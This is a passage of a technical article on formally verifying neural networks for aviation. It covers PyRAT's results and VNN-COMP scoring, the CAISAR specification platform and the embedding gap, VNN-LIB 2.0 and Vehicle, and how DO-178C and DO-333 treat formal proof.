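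| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 4 | 19 | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

Some of the properties are false, so no method could prove them all. PyRAT found counterexamples to 2 of the LinearizeNN properties, 47 of the ACAS Xu properties and 12 of the CIFAR-100 properties.

### Networks with few inputs

The mooring line network comes from a collaboration with the engineering company Technip Energies. It has three layers of 25 neurons and detects when one of the lines holding an offshore platform in place has failed. The four properties cover wide ranges of inputs, which leaves between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs unstable. PyRAT therefore could not settle any of the properties in a single analysis, but it settled all four with every form of splitting.

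With input splitting, ordinary zonotopes needed 14,124 analyses of about 0.006 seconds each, taking 95 seconds in total. Constrained zonotopes, which are more precise, needed only 4,576 analyses, but each took about 0.03 seconds, so the total rose to 140 seconds. Splitting the ReLUs instead reduced the number of analyses to 2,300 and the time to 95 seconds. Hybrid zonotopes, which describe the network exactly, took 6.28 seconds.

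Most of those 6.28 seconds were spent running Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Since such solvers often don't control rounding errors, the fastest proofs probably come with a weaker guarantee than the slower ones.

LinearizeNN concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the steering network is joined to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Each property requires the steering output to stay close to a linear formula. With ordinary zonotopes and input splitting, PyRAT settled all 60 properties in about two minutes. These proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera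 may record others.

The 186 ACAS Xu properties are Katz and colleagues' original ten, with the first four checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. PyRAT had 116 seconds for each. Using constrained zonotopes with input splitting, it settled all but one and took 49 minutes for the whole set. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours for its 41 proofs of property 1 alone, though on different hardware. The extra precision of constrained zonotopes helped here because these properties take longer to prove. With ordinary zonotopes, PyRAT took 56 minutes and settled fewer. With hybrid zonotopes, it ran for five hours and proved 22. An ACAS Xu network has four times as many ReLUs as the mooring line network, and the solver could rarely finish within the time limit.

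### An image network

One test used a network with 2.5 million parameters and CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Each property was local robustness around one photograph, and PyRAT had 100 seconds per property. Using constrained zonotopes without input splitting, PyRAT proved eight properties. Input splitting took more than two hours in total and proved no more. ReLU splitting raised the number proved to 32 and left 56 undecided.

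Input splitting works well with five inputs but hardly at all with 3,072, as expected from how the method works.

PyRAT would probably prove more than 32% on an ordinary sample, because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the photographs that a basic version of its own method could already verify. However, the experiment ran on a GPU, where PyRAT can't guarantee its results against rounding errors.

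### How VNN-COMP scores a verifier

VNN-COMP runs all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses a machine with or without a GPU. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give the scoring rules, which stayed the same in 2025:

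- a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points
- a timeout, an error or "unknown" earns nothing
- a wrong answer costs 150 points

One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. Verifiers must answer within the time limit but get no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, and add up the results. This gives every benchmark the same weight, so the 12 problems in a 2025 benchmark on control systems counted for as much as the 1,080 in one on sentence classification.

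The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other verifier loses 150 points. A false proof is not penalised if nobody finds a counterexample.

The teams propose benchmarks and vote on them. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams want it. Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark but must fix them before the organisers publish the final problems. CEA-List paid for the computing in 2024 and shared the cost with the software company MathWorks in 2025. The organisers publish the results and the scoring scripts, so anyone can recalculate the ranking.

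### PyRAT's places

PyRAT came third in 2023, its first year. In 2024 it came second out of eight with 1,000.8 points, behind α,β-CROWN, which scored the maximum of 1,200. PyRAT would have come third without a formatting fault in the output of NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University. NeuralSAT wrote its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program expected, so the program treated them as wrong answers and NeuralSAT finished last with a score of 0. When Brix and colleagues corrected for the fault, NeuralSAT's score rose to 1,113.1.

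At VNN-COMP 2025, PyRAT came third out of seven tools with 1,228.4 points out of a possible 1,600, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,566.9 and NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. Both of those tools ran on a GPU, as they had the year before, while PyRAT ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Hardware may therefore explain some of the gap on image networks. The seventh VNN-COMP was scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

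### Where PyRAT falls behind

The table shows the percentage of problems that each verifier solved on eleven of the sixteen main benchmarks in 2025.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Metaroom (indoor camera images) | 5,376 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
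| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 92.7 | 100 | 97.3 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 90.6 | 100 | 99.1 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 2–6 | 66.7 | 100 | 83.3 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2–100 | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 51.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 43 | 64.5 | 56 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 1–308 | 20.6 | 100 | 61.9 |

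PyRAT was within three percentage points of α,β-CROWN on four of the other five benchmarks. It has no result on the fifth, which contains hidden counterexamples.

PyRAT tends to do well with few inputs and badly with many, but the table shows exceptions in Metaroom and SAT ReLU. Metaroom has more inputs than CIFAR-100, yet PyRAT solved all of it. Its properties concern tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so each pixel can change only slightly and most ReLUs probably stay stable. The size of the input box therefore matters as well as the number of inputs. SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. No network had more than 100 inputs, but PyRAT completed only 9 of the 50 proofs, although it found all 50 counterexamples.

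Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT had roughly 500 more timeouts than α,β-CROWN in 2024, about 400 of them on properties that were true. They trace this to problems with large input spaces, such as CIFAR-100, and conclude that PyRAT needs better ways of choosing which ReLUs to split. The detailed results from Brix and colleagues support this only in part. On the main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 422 more proofs than PyRAT:

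- 144 on safeNLP
- 141 on NN4Sys
- 83 on TinyImageNet
- 50 on CIFAR-100
- 4 on other benchmarks

The two photograph benchmarks account for less than a third of the difference. Two thirds come from safeNLP and NN4Sys, whose networks have at most 308 inputs. The safeNLP networks are small, with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. But halving the range of each input once would produce more than a billion boxes, and the time limit is 20 seconds. Thirty inputs may therefore be too many for PyRAT's input splitting, which is its strongest method.

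PyRAT improved in several areas between 2024 and 2025. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network that is hard to verify, it scored nothing in 2024 but proved 83 of 200 properties in 2025, more than NeuralSAT's 67. On TinyImageNet it solved 103 of 200 problems, up from 79. But the overall gap between it and α,β-CROWN hardly changed, going from 525 solved problems in 2024 to 483 in 2025, when the set of benchmarks was somewhat larger.

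### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

PyRAT had no wrong answers on the main benchmarks under the official rules in 2024 or 2025, which helped its ranking. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NeuralSAT solved 112 problems and PyRAT solved 86. But NeuralSAT also gave four wrong answers, which reduced its score to 520 points, compared with PyRAT's 860.

In 2025 the organisers noticed that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another. They therefore published a second ranking, which also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of breaking a property. Two of PyRAT's Metaroom proofs counted as wrong in this ranking, and its score on that benchmark dropped from 100 to 68.7. It still came third overall. Both proofs may still be correct, since an input that only nearly breaks a property doesn't refute it.

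More seriously, a verifier could make false claims that no competitor exposes. In 2024, researchers built a benchmark to test for this by training networks to contain counterexamples hidden from the usual attacks. Because the researchers know that a counterexample exists, they can recognise a false proof even if no verifier finds the counterexample. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of only two verifiers found to be correct. However, a verifier only has to avoid claiming a proof to pass.

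In 2025, VNN-COMP included a version of this test proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 but reported 12 others as proved, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18 as proved and found no counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that such reported proofs probably indicate a bug. The official ranking still awarded 10 points for each, and only the second ranking, which used a small tolerance, penalised them. NeuralSAT finished 202 points ahead of PyRAT in the official ranking, and 84 of those points came from this benchmark.

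### Competition rank and use on an aircraft

For an aircraft manufacturer, PyRAT's record of wrong answers is more useful than its rank. PyRAT reported 1,944 proofs on the main benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, and no competitor refuted any of them under the official rules. This is good evidence that its programmers implemented the method carefully, although some false proofs could have gone unnoticed. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, fifteen correct answers make up for a false proof, and NeuralSAT came second in 2025 despite five wrong answers. In a safety case, proofs of other properties can't make up for a false one, which may hide the fault the engineers were looking for.

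The time limits also matter less outside the competition. VNN-COMP caps each benchmark at six hours in total, so most problems get between 20 seconds and a few minutes. An engineer who has to verify one network before certification could let PyRAT run for days. The extra time might turn some of its timeouts into proofs, particularly on networks with few inputs, but it may help less on image networks, which require ReLU splitting.

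PyRAT's rank also reflects many problems unrelated to flying, and much of its deficit comes from those involving databases, sentences and logical formulas. On the three main benchmarks directly about aircraft, it solved all but one of the 308 problems in 2025, practically the same result as the winner, α,β-CROWN. A manufacturer with a small network that takes physical quantities as inputs would therefore have little reason to prefer α,β-CROWN on performance alone. α,β-CROWN does have an advantage for networks that take camera images as inputs, but it also left more than a third of the CIFAR-100 problems unsolved.

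## CAISAR: one specification language for many verifiers

A verifier checks only the property in the file it receives. PyRAT solved nearly all the aircraft problems in VNN-COMP, but those problems were already written in VNN-LIB. An engineer with a new requirement has to write it in that format first, and many requirements don't fit. CAISAR, CEA-List's open-source specification platform, lets the engineer write a property once in a more expressive language and translates it for nine different tools.

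### What VNN-LIB leaves out

VNN-LIB began as a format for local robustness, and its first version still reflects this. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, the main paper on the tool, reduce a VNN-LIB 1.0 specification to a single formula. For fixed bounds a, b, c and d, a chosen output p and a set K of other outputs, the file requires that

for every x with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for all i: cⱼ ≤ N(x)ⱼ ≤ dⱼ for all j, and N(x)ₚ ≤ N(x)ₖ for all k in K.

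All the constraints are linear, and they all concern one run of one network.

The formula cannot express symmetry, for example, because symmetry compares the outputs for two different inputs. If a collision avoidance network advises a left turn in one encounter, it should advise a right turn in the mirror image. The first paper on the platform, *CAISAR*, reported a symmetry test on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with AIMOS, a CEA-List tool that transforms inputs and checks whether the outputs change as expected. The answers matched in between 89.7% and 99.8% of cases, depending on the previous advisory. But AIMOS only samples inputs, so it can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

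Requirements that involve two networks have the same problem. An engineer who quantises a network may want a proof that the smaller version's outputs stay close to the original's. If one network processes the output of another, the requirement usually concerns the final result, which neither network produces alone.

The format is also awkward to use because it needs bounds for every input, which makes the file for a large image too long to check by reading. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 never formally defined its syntax, and that verifiers ended up with incompatible variants.

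### The embedding gap

Physical units cause a less obvious problem. The first ACAS Xu property is about feet and feet per second, but the networks never receive such numbers. Other code normalises each input before the network runs and converts the scores back afterwards:

- network input = (physical value − mean) / range
- score = network output × range + mean

For the scores, the mean is about 7.519 and the range about 373.950. The requirement that the clear-of-conflict score be at most 1,500 therefore means that the network's raw output must be at most

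(1,500 − 7.519) / 373.950 ≈ 3.991.

The specifications that verifiers usually run contain converted values like this one, so an engineer who knows the requirement can't recognise it in the file without also knowing the constants.

The embedding gap is the difference between a property stated in physical units and the property checked on the network's transformed inputs. For example, if a team retrains a network on new data and the normalisation constants change, the old specification file still runs and the verifier may still return True, but the proof now concerns a different requirement.

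Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a position paper with co-authors from CEA-List, define the gap more exactly. An embedding function e turns physical quantities into network inputs, and an unembedding function u turns the outputs back. The system then computes u(f(e(x))), where f is the network. The engineer wants a property Φ of this whole function, while the verifier proves a property Ξ of f alone. The proof is useful only if

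for every network g: Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no place for e or u, so a reader can't check this implication from the file.

A tool can close the gap by translating Φ into a suitable Ξ, as in the conversion of 1,500 to 3.991. CAISAR instead builds e and u into the network, so that the verifier works on the whole function and Φ needs no translation.

### From WhyML to a verifier

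CAISAR extends Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct, and its users write properties in Why3's language, WhyML. WhyML is strongly typed, so it rejects meaningless expressions, such as a comparison between a vector and a number, before verification starts. CAISAR adds vectors, datasets and machine learning models. The function read_model loads a network from an ONNX file, and nn @@ v denotes the output of the network nn for the vector v.

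In this language, the first ACAS Xu property is a short function with a contract. The precondition requires five valid inputs and an intruder that is distant and slow, with the limits in feet and feet per second. The function normalises the inputs, applies the network, picks out the clear-of-conflict score and converts it back. The postcondition requires the result to be at most 1,500. A reviewer can compare every number with the original requirement and can also check the normalisation constants.

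Why3 combines the function and its contract into one logical goal. CAISAR then interprets the goal, evaluating everything that doesn't depend on the unknown input. It loads the network, replaces the input vector with five separate symbols and applies the normalisation formula to each. If a property covers every sample in a dataset, CAISAR reads the dataset file and produces a condition for each sample.

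CAISAR also converts the network into its own format, the Neural Intermediate Representation. This is a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show where each result goes next. It resembles ONNX but covers only some of the 193 ONNX operators.

Next, CAISAR looks for parts of the goal that VNN-LIB can't express, in this case the arithmetic between the physical inputs and the network, and between the network and the final score. It adds each operation to the graph as a new node and deletes the arithmetic from the goal. VNN-LIB can express the remaining goal, which consists of bounds on five inputs in physical units and one output that must not exceed 1,500. PyRAT does something similar on a small scale when it adds a linear layer to compare two outputs.

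Finally, CAISAR writes the new graph and the reduced goal to files, calls the user's chosen verifier and reports the result. Four of the nine supported tools are neural network verifiers: PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Marabou, a later verifier from Katz and colleagues. SAVer handles support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and AIMOS runs tests. The other three, cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo, are general-purpose logical solvers, and CAISAR writes out the network itself as formulas for them.

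### Merging two networks into a third

The same method works when a property involves several networks. Alberti and colleagues give an example with a network N₁ that has one input and a network N₂ that has two. The property to prove is

N₂(N₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + N₁(x₀) > 0

for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given bounds. It uses N₁ twice, feeds one of the results into N₂ and does arithmetic on both an input and an output. VNN-LIB 1.0 allows none of this. CAISAR therefore builds a third network, N₃:

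1. Create a single input vector (x₀, x₁, ε) and add nodes that extract each component.
2. Add x₁ and ε.
3. Insert a copy of N₁ that takes x₁ as its input.
4. Join its output and x₁ + ε into a vector of length two, and pass this to a copy of N₂.
5. Insert another copy of N₁ that takes x₀ as its input, and add its output to that of N₂.

The property is now N₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, with bounds on three inputs. Any verifier that supports the operators in the graph can attempt to verify it.

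Verifying N₁ and N₂ separately and then combining the results would lose information. Suppose that N₁(x) = ReLU(x) and N₂(a, b) = a − b, that x₀ and x₁ lie between 1 and 2, and that ε lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the networks are analysed separately, N₁(x₁) lies in [1, 2] and x₁ + ε in [0.9, 2.1], so the output of N₂ is only known to lie in [−1.1, 1.1]. Adding N₁(x₀), which lies in [1, 2], gives [−0.1, 3.1], and the proof fails. In the merged network, a zonotope analysis tracks x₁ through both arguments of N₂, so the x₁ terms cancel. This leaves x₀ − ε, which is at least 0.9, and the property holds.

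Roy and colleagues call merging an unsatisfactory workaround, because a verifier can't detect that two parts of the graph are copies of the same network, and so can't reuse the bounds it has computed for one copy on the other. They also object that the verifier analyses a merged file that won't be installed on the aircraft. The aircraft would run N₁ and N₂ from their own files, with the arithmetic in separate code.

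A proof about N₃ therefore depends on CAISAR's translation, and a fault there could make a verifier prove the property for the wrong network. Roy and colleagues point out that nobody can formally prove such a translation correct when its target language has no defined meaning, as was the case with VNN-LIB 1.0. CAISAR can at least save the merged network as an ONNX file, so an engineer can run it on many inputs and compare the results with those of the original system.

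### What CAISAR cannot pass on

WhyML can express some properties that CAISAR cannot translate. The most important have alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x in X there is an x′ in X′ for which the network satisfies some condition". A counterexample would be an x for which every x′ fails, and confirming that would require a proof. VNN-LIB has no quantifiers, so CAISAR has to remove them before it writes the file. It can do this when all the quantifiers are "for every", but generally not when "for every" and "there is" alternate.

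CAISAR also requires every vector to have a known length, because it replaces each vector with its components. It therefore can't handle properties about inputs of arbitrary length, such as sentences.

Conditionals are a problem because few verifiers support ONNX's "if" operator, which could represent a rule such as "below 1,000 feet, use the other network". CAISAR would have to split the property into one problem for each branch, and the number of problems could grow quickly. Alberti and colleagues therefore move only simple linear arithmetic into the network. They consider it an open question how much of a specification belongs there, since a richer specification is easier for the user but may be harder for the verifier.

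### ACAS Xu in physical units

Alberti and colleagues tested the platform in three ways in their 2025 paper. They first ran the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, in two versions. One used the usual normalised values, and the other used physical units with the conversions built into the network. In the table, they counted an answer as wrong if the verifier reported a counterexample to a property that other verifiers proved.

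| Verifier | Normalised values | Physical units |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 right, 4 timeouts | 2 right, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 10 right | 7 right, 3 crashes |
| Marabou | 7 right, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 crashes |
| Marabou's Python wrapper | 7 right, 1 wrong, 2 timeouts | 4 wrong, 6 timeouts |

Alberti and colleagues write that the edited networks preserve PyRAT's verdict on every property. No verdict was reversed, but only properties 1 and 2 support this claim. Four others went from a proof to a timeout, and the remaining four timed out in both versions. The results for nnenum are better evidence that the translation is correct. For seven properties, nnenum gave the same answer in both versions, six true and one false. It crashed on the other three, which Alberti and colleagues trace to a known bug in how it reads ONNX files.

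Physical units shouldn't make the mathematical problem harder. Normalisation is linear, so it adds no ReLUs and no approximation error. A tool could even absorb it into the first layer. If that layer computes Wz + b, and z = (x − m)/r is the normalised input, then

Wz + b = (W/r)x + (b − W(m/r)),

where the divisions apply to each input separately. This is a layer of the same size with different numbers in it. CAISAR instead handles each input on its own, with a chain of small nodes for every component. Verifiers run fastest on a few large matrix operations, and Alberti and colleagues blame this fragmentation for the extra time.

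It may not be the whole explanation. PyRAT's time for property 1 rose only from 8 to 11 seconds, but property 10, which had taken 13 seconds, timed out after 246. nnenum hardly slowed down on the problems it completed. The software published with the paper, *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), runs PyRAT with different settings for the two versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new nodes.

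PyRAT's results on the normalised values are also surprisingly weak. In Lemesle and colleagues' own tests, PyRAT failed to settle only one of the standard ACAS Xu problems, which include these ten, with no more time for each. At least three of its four timeouts here must therefore come from the machine, the settings or the form in which CAISAR presented the problem. For an engineer, this matters more than the effect of the units. CAISAR's users do not have to learn each verifier's input format, but apparently they may still need to know how to tune the verifier.

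Marabou failed on all ten properties in physical units because it doesn't support the operator that CAISAR's method needs to join separate values into a vector. Marabou's Python wrapper does support it, but gave no correct answers in physical units. The wrapper reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, all of which hold. It also got property 10 wrong with the normalised values, although Marabou itself proved it.

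Alberti and colleagues suspect that numerical precision is the cause. Marabou's wrapper warned of degraded floating-point accuracy during the runs on property 10, and CAISAR's specifications use double precision while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. Further checks showed that Marabou and its wrapper behave inconsistently, which the team reported to Marabou's developers.

A false counterexample is easier to detect than a false proof, but it could send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The episode is also the paper's best argument for a common platform, because the error was discovered when several verifiers were given the same specification and one gave a different result.

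The experiment also qualifies the paper's claim that CAISAR works with existing verifiers without modifying them. The published software includes one patch that removes Marabou's requirement that all inputs have the same shape, and another that lets an input appear more than once in a graph that nnenum reads. According to the accompanying notes, this "somewhat contradicts" the claim. The patches change only how the tools read a network, but a user who downloads the standard versions may have the same problems.

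### Support vector machines

The second test concerns a support vector machine. With two classes, this model compares an input with its support vectors, which are training examples near the border between the classes. It multiplies each comparison by a learned coefficient, adds up the results for each class, takes the difference and adds a constant. The sign of the total decides the class. With more than two classes, the model does this for every pair of classes and gives the winner of each pair one vote. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and each class gets between 0 and 9 votes.

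A neural network graph can represent all these steps. The comparisons amount to a matrix multiplication, followed in some versions by a non-linear function. The coefficients and constants form another layer, the vote is a sign function, and a last layer counts the votes. CAISAR can therefore turn a support vector machine into a graph and give it to a neural network verifier.

Alberti and colleagues tried this on a linear support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits. They checked local robustness around ten images with PyRAT and with SAVer, which was built for support vector machines. Both tools found the machine robust around the same eight images and not around the other two. SAVer took about 45 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT took about 20 seconds, roughly 450 times as long.

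The agreement is encouraging, although ten images and one linear model are a small sample. PyRAT took between 18.6 and 22 seconds whether or not the property held, which suggests that much of that time is fixed overhead, such as reading and preparing the graph. If so, the CAISAR team may be able to cut the time a lot, and says it is working on this.

For robustness alone, SAVer is the better choice. The case for the slower route is that SAVer can check only robustness and no longer seems to be under active development, while any verifier that supports a graph's operators can check it. The graph could also form part of a larger system. In 2022 the CAISAR team already had an industrial problem in which a support vector machine processes the output of a neural network.

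### Properties of two networks

The third test is the most relevant to CAISAR's purpose, and it produced the weakest results. Alberti and colleagues wrote two properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express. In the first, the output of one network is the input of another. If each component of the original input changes by at most 0.01, the second network must still prefer the class given in the dataset. The second property limits the difference between two networks with five inputs:

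for every x in [0, 1]⁵: |N₁(x)₀ − N₂(x)₀| ≤ 0.125.

This is the kind of guarantee an engineer would want after quantising a network.

PyRAT and nnenum both failed to settle the first property within an hour. Marabou's Python wrapper returned "invalid", most likely because it had found a counterexample. The wrapper had reported four false counterexamples on ACAS Xu in physical units, so that answer is weak evidence until someone runs the two networks on the input. On the second property, every verifier timed out.

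The paper contains no proof of any property that involves two networks, but it shows that an engineer can write such a property in a few lines and that CAISAR can turn it into files that verifiers accept. This is an advance, because before version 2.0 CAISAR's users could write these properties but not send them to a verifier, according to *[ANN] CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*. Whether current verifiers can prove useful properties of this kind is still an open question. Merging two networks puts the ReLUs of both into one problem, so the number of possible sign combinations is the product of the numbers for each network.

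Alberti and colleagues also didn't run α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP winner, on any of the three sets of problems, although CAISAR supports it. α,β-CROWN might have settled some of the properties that the other verifiers couldn't.

### Releases since 2022

CAISAR has gained these abilities gradually. It is written mostly in the programming language OCaml, and the table follows the changelog on its page on the OCaml website, *package caisar* (2025).

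| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | July 2022 | first public release |
| 0.2 | June 2023 | α,β-CROWN and nnenum, VNN-LIB output, first manual |
| 1.0 | December 2023 | vectors and datasets in WhyML, interpretation |
| 2.0 | June 2024 | merging of several networks, ACAS Xu with explicit normalisation |
| 3.0 | January 2025 | more operators for general-purpose solvers, simpler installation |
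| 4.0 | June 2025 | quantised networks, support vector machines as graphs |
| 5.0 | December 2025 | global robustness, a common precision setting for all verifiers |

OCaml lists CAISAR 6.0 as the latest version. The software is free to use and modify under the LGPL licence. CEA-List names two groups of outside users, at the Technical University of Dortmund and the University of Edinburgh's Lab for AI Verification.

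Global robustness, which arrived with version 5.0, covers a whole input domain D instead of the surroundings of one input, for example by requiring that

for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, the outputs N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ.

Replacing the last condition with "the network chooses the same class" would make the property false for every classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected domain. Such a classifier has a border between classes, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. One remedy is to require the same class only where the network's confidence is high enough, and Alberti and colleagues list confidence-based properties among their next goals.

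Global robustness is hard to verify because it compares two runs of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs and inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, the merged problem has ten inputs instead of five, so splitting the inputs produces many more boxes. Verifiers have timed out on simpler comparisons of two networks, so many proofs seem unlikely soon, except perhaps for very small networks.

CAISAR has made less progress towards choosing a verifier automatically. In 2022 the team wanted it to pick a suitable tool, so that users wouldn't have to know the differences between verifiers, and eventually to learn from past problems which strategy to suggest. In the 2025 experiments, the user still named the verifier and its settings on the command line, and Alberti and colleagues described the rules for recommending one as work in progress. PyRAT's unexpected timeouts on ACAS Xu suggest that these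 rules would be valuable.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 and Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 may soon make some of CAISAR's merging unnecessary. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version of the format five days before CAISAR 5.0 came out. For the earlier example, a VNN-LIB 2.0 file could declare N₁ twice and N₂ once, and require the first input of N₂ to equal the output of one copy of N₁. It can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to networks with the same structure but different weights, so that a verifier can reuse its bounds. This answers both of Roy and colleagues' objections to merging, since the verifier reads the original files and the specification identifies the copies.

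The new format also makes the treatment of rounding explicit. A file must give the number type of each input and output, which can be a machine type such as 32-bit floating point or a special type called "real". The "real" type permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, so the result may not hold exactly for the program that runs. Most of PyRAT's guarantees are of this real-number kind.

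Roy and colleagues thank several members of the CAISAR and PyRAT teams for their help with the VNN-LIB 2.0 standard. CAISAR will still be useful because the standard has no quantifiers, no datasets and no way to define a function, such as a normalisation, and use it by name. A verifier may also declare that it accepts only one network at a time, in which case multiple networks must still be merged.

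Daggitt also leads the development of Vehicle (short for "verification condition language"), the closest alternative to CAISAR. According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt and Kokke, 2024), the user writes a property of the neural network once and Vehicle compiles it for three purposes. Machine learning frameworks can use it during training, automated verifiers can try to prove it, and an interactive theorem prover can use the result in a proof about the whole program.

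Both languages let the user state the embedding explicitly. Vehicle's compiler then translates the property into one about the network alone, while CAISAR adds the embedding to the network. For a linear normalisation, both methods should give the same verdict. Vehicle's method has the advantage of giving the verifier the original network, without the extra nodes that apparently slowed PyRAT down.

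Vehicle's link to the theorem prover Agda is also useful for a system like ACAS Xu. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move after each piece of advice, so proving that the network gives the right advice in each situation isn't enough to show that they will. In Agda, a user can prove properties of the complete program, using the network's verified property as one step. Alberti and colleagues present nothing comparable for CAISAR, although it is based on Why3, which was designed for proofs about whole programs.

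CAISAR's advantage is the number of tools it supports. Alberti and colleagues consider Vehicle promising but argue that a specification language also has to compile to a wide range of verifiers. An engineer who wants to check the same property with PyRAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, or to check a support vector machine, has more reason to choose CAISAR. Vehicle is currently the better starting point for proofs about the software around the network.

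## How aviation certification treats formal proof and machine learning

A proof from PyRAT is useful to an aircraft manufacturer only if a certification authority accepts it as evidence. The main authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both recognise DO-178C, the standard for developing airborne software. Since 2011 it has allowed formal proofs to replace some tests, a practice Airbus had already begun with a French tool. But DO-178C assumes that people write software from requirements, and the standard for trained networks was still a draft in early December 2026.

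### When a proof can replace a test

Under DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements that specify what each small unit of code must do. They write the source code, compile it and check the result of every step against the previous one. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the underlying principle that engineers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

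Much of the evidence comes from tests that engineers derive from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. They also measure structural coverage, for instance whether the tests execute every statement in the code. A statement that no test reaches may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

This process has an excellent safety record but is expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot et al., 2013), which has co-authors from Airbus and ONERA, reports that nobody had died because of wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous version, DO-178B, appeared in 1992. It also reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

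DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. It covers deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. Any of them can replace tests of whether the code meets its requirements, provided the tool is sound. Engineers must also justify their assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can produce. If they prove a property of the source code, they have to show that it still holds for the compiled program.

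Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, which doesn't run any test cases. DO-333 replaces it with four checks:

- the proofs cover every requirement
- the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output
- no output depends on an input in a way the designers didn't intend
- no code lacks a corresponding requirement

Engineers have to do the last check, for superfluous code, by review or some other non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that a practical formal tool would miss some of this code, which would make the tool unsound for this check.

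### Tool qualification

If engineers rely on a tool's answer without checking it, a bug in the tool can hide a bug in the aircraft. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) sets out how to qualify a tool, which means demonstrating that it is fit for a particular use. The qualification applies only to the tool's use in one project.

DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification. Level 1, the strictest, is for tools that could introduce an error into level A software, such as code generators. A verifier can miss an error but can't introduce one, so it normally falls under level 5, the least strict. Level 4 applies if engineers also use the verifier's results to justify skipping other verification or development work on level A or B software.

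At level 5, the user has to specify what the tool must do in its intended use and test that it does so in the environment where engineers will run it. Level 4 also requires evidence about how the tool's developers specified and built it. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the ED standards, expects to revise ED-215 in 2029, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

A tool may not need qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their safety work.

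### Caveat and Astrée at Airbus

The main precedent for formal proof in aviation comes from French research. Caveat, a CEA tool that proves properties of C programs, preceded Frama-C, which the CEA still develops. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* presented the first trials at Airbus in 1999. Airbus began using Caveat in development in 2002, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009).

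Airbus calls the method unit proof, because it replaces the unit tests that check low-level requirements:

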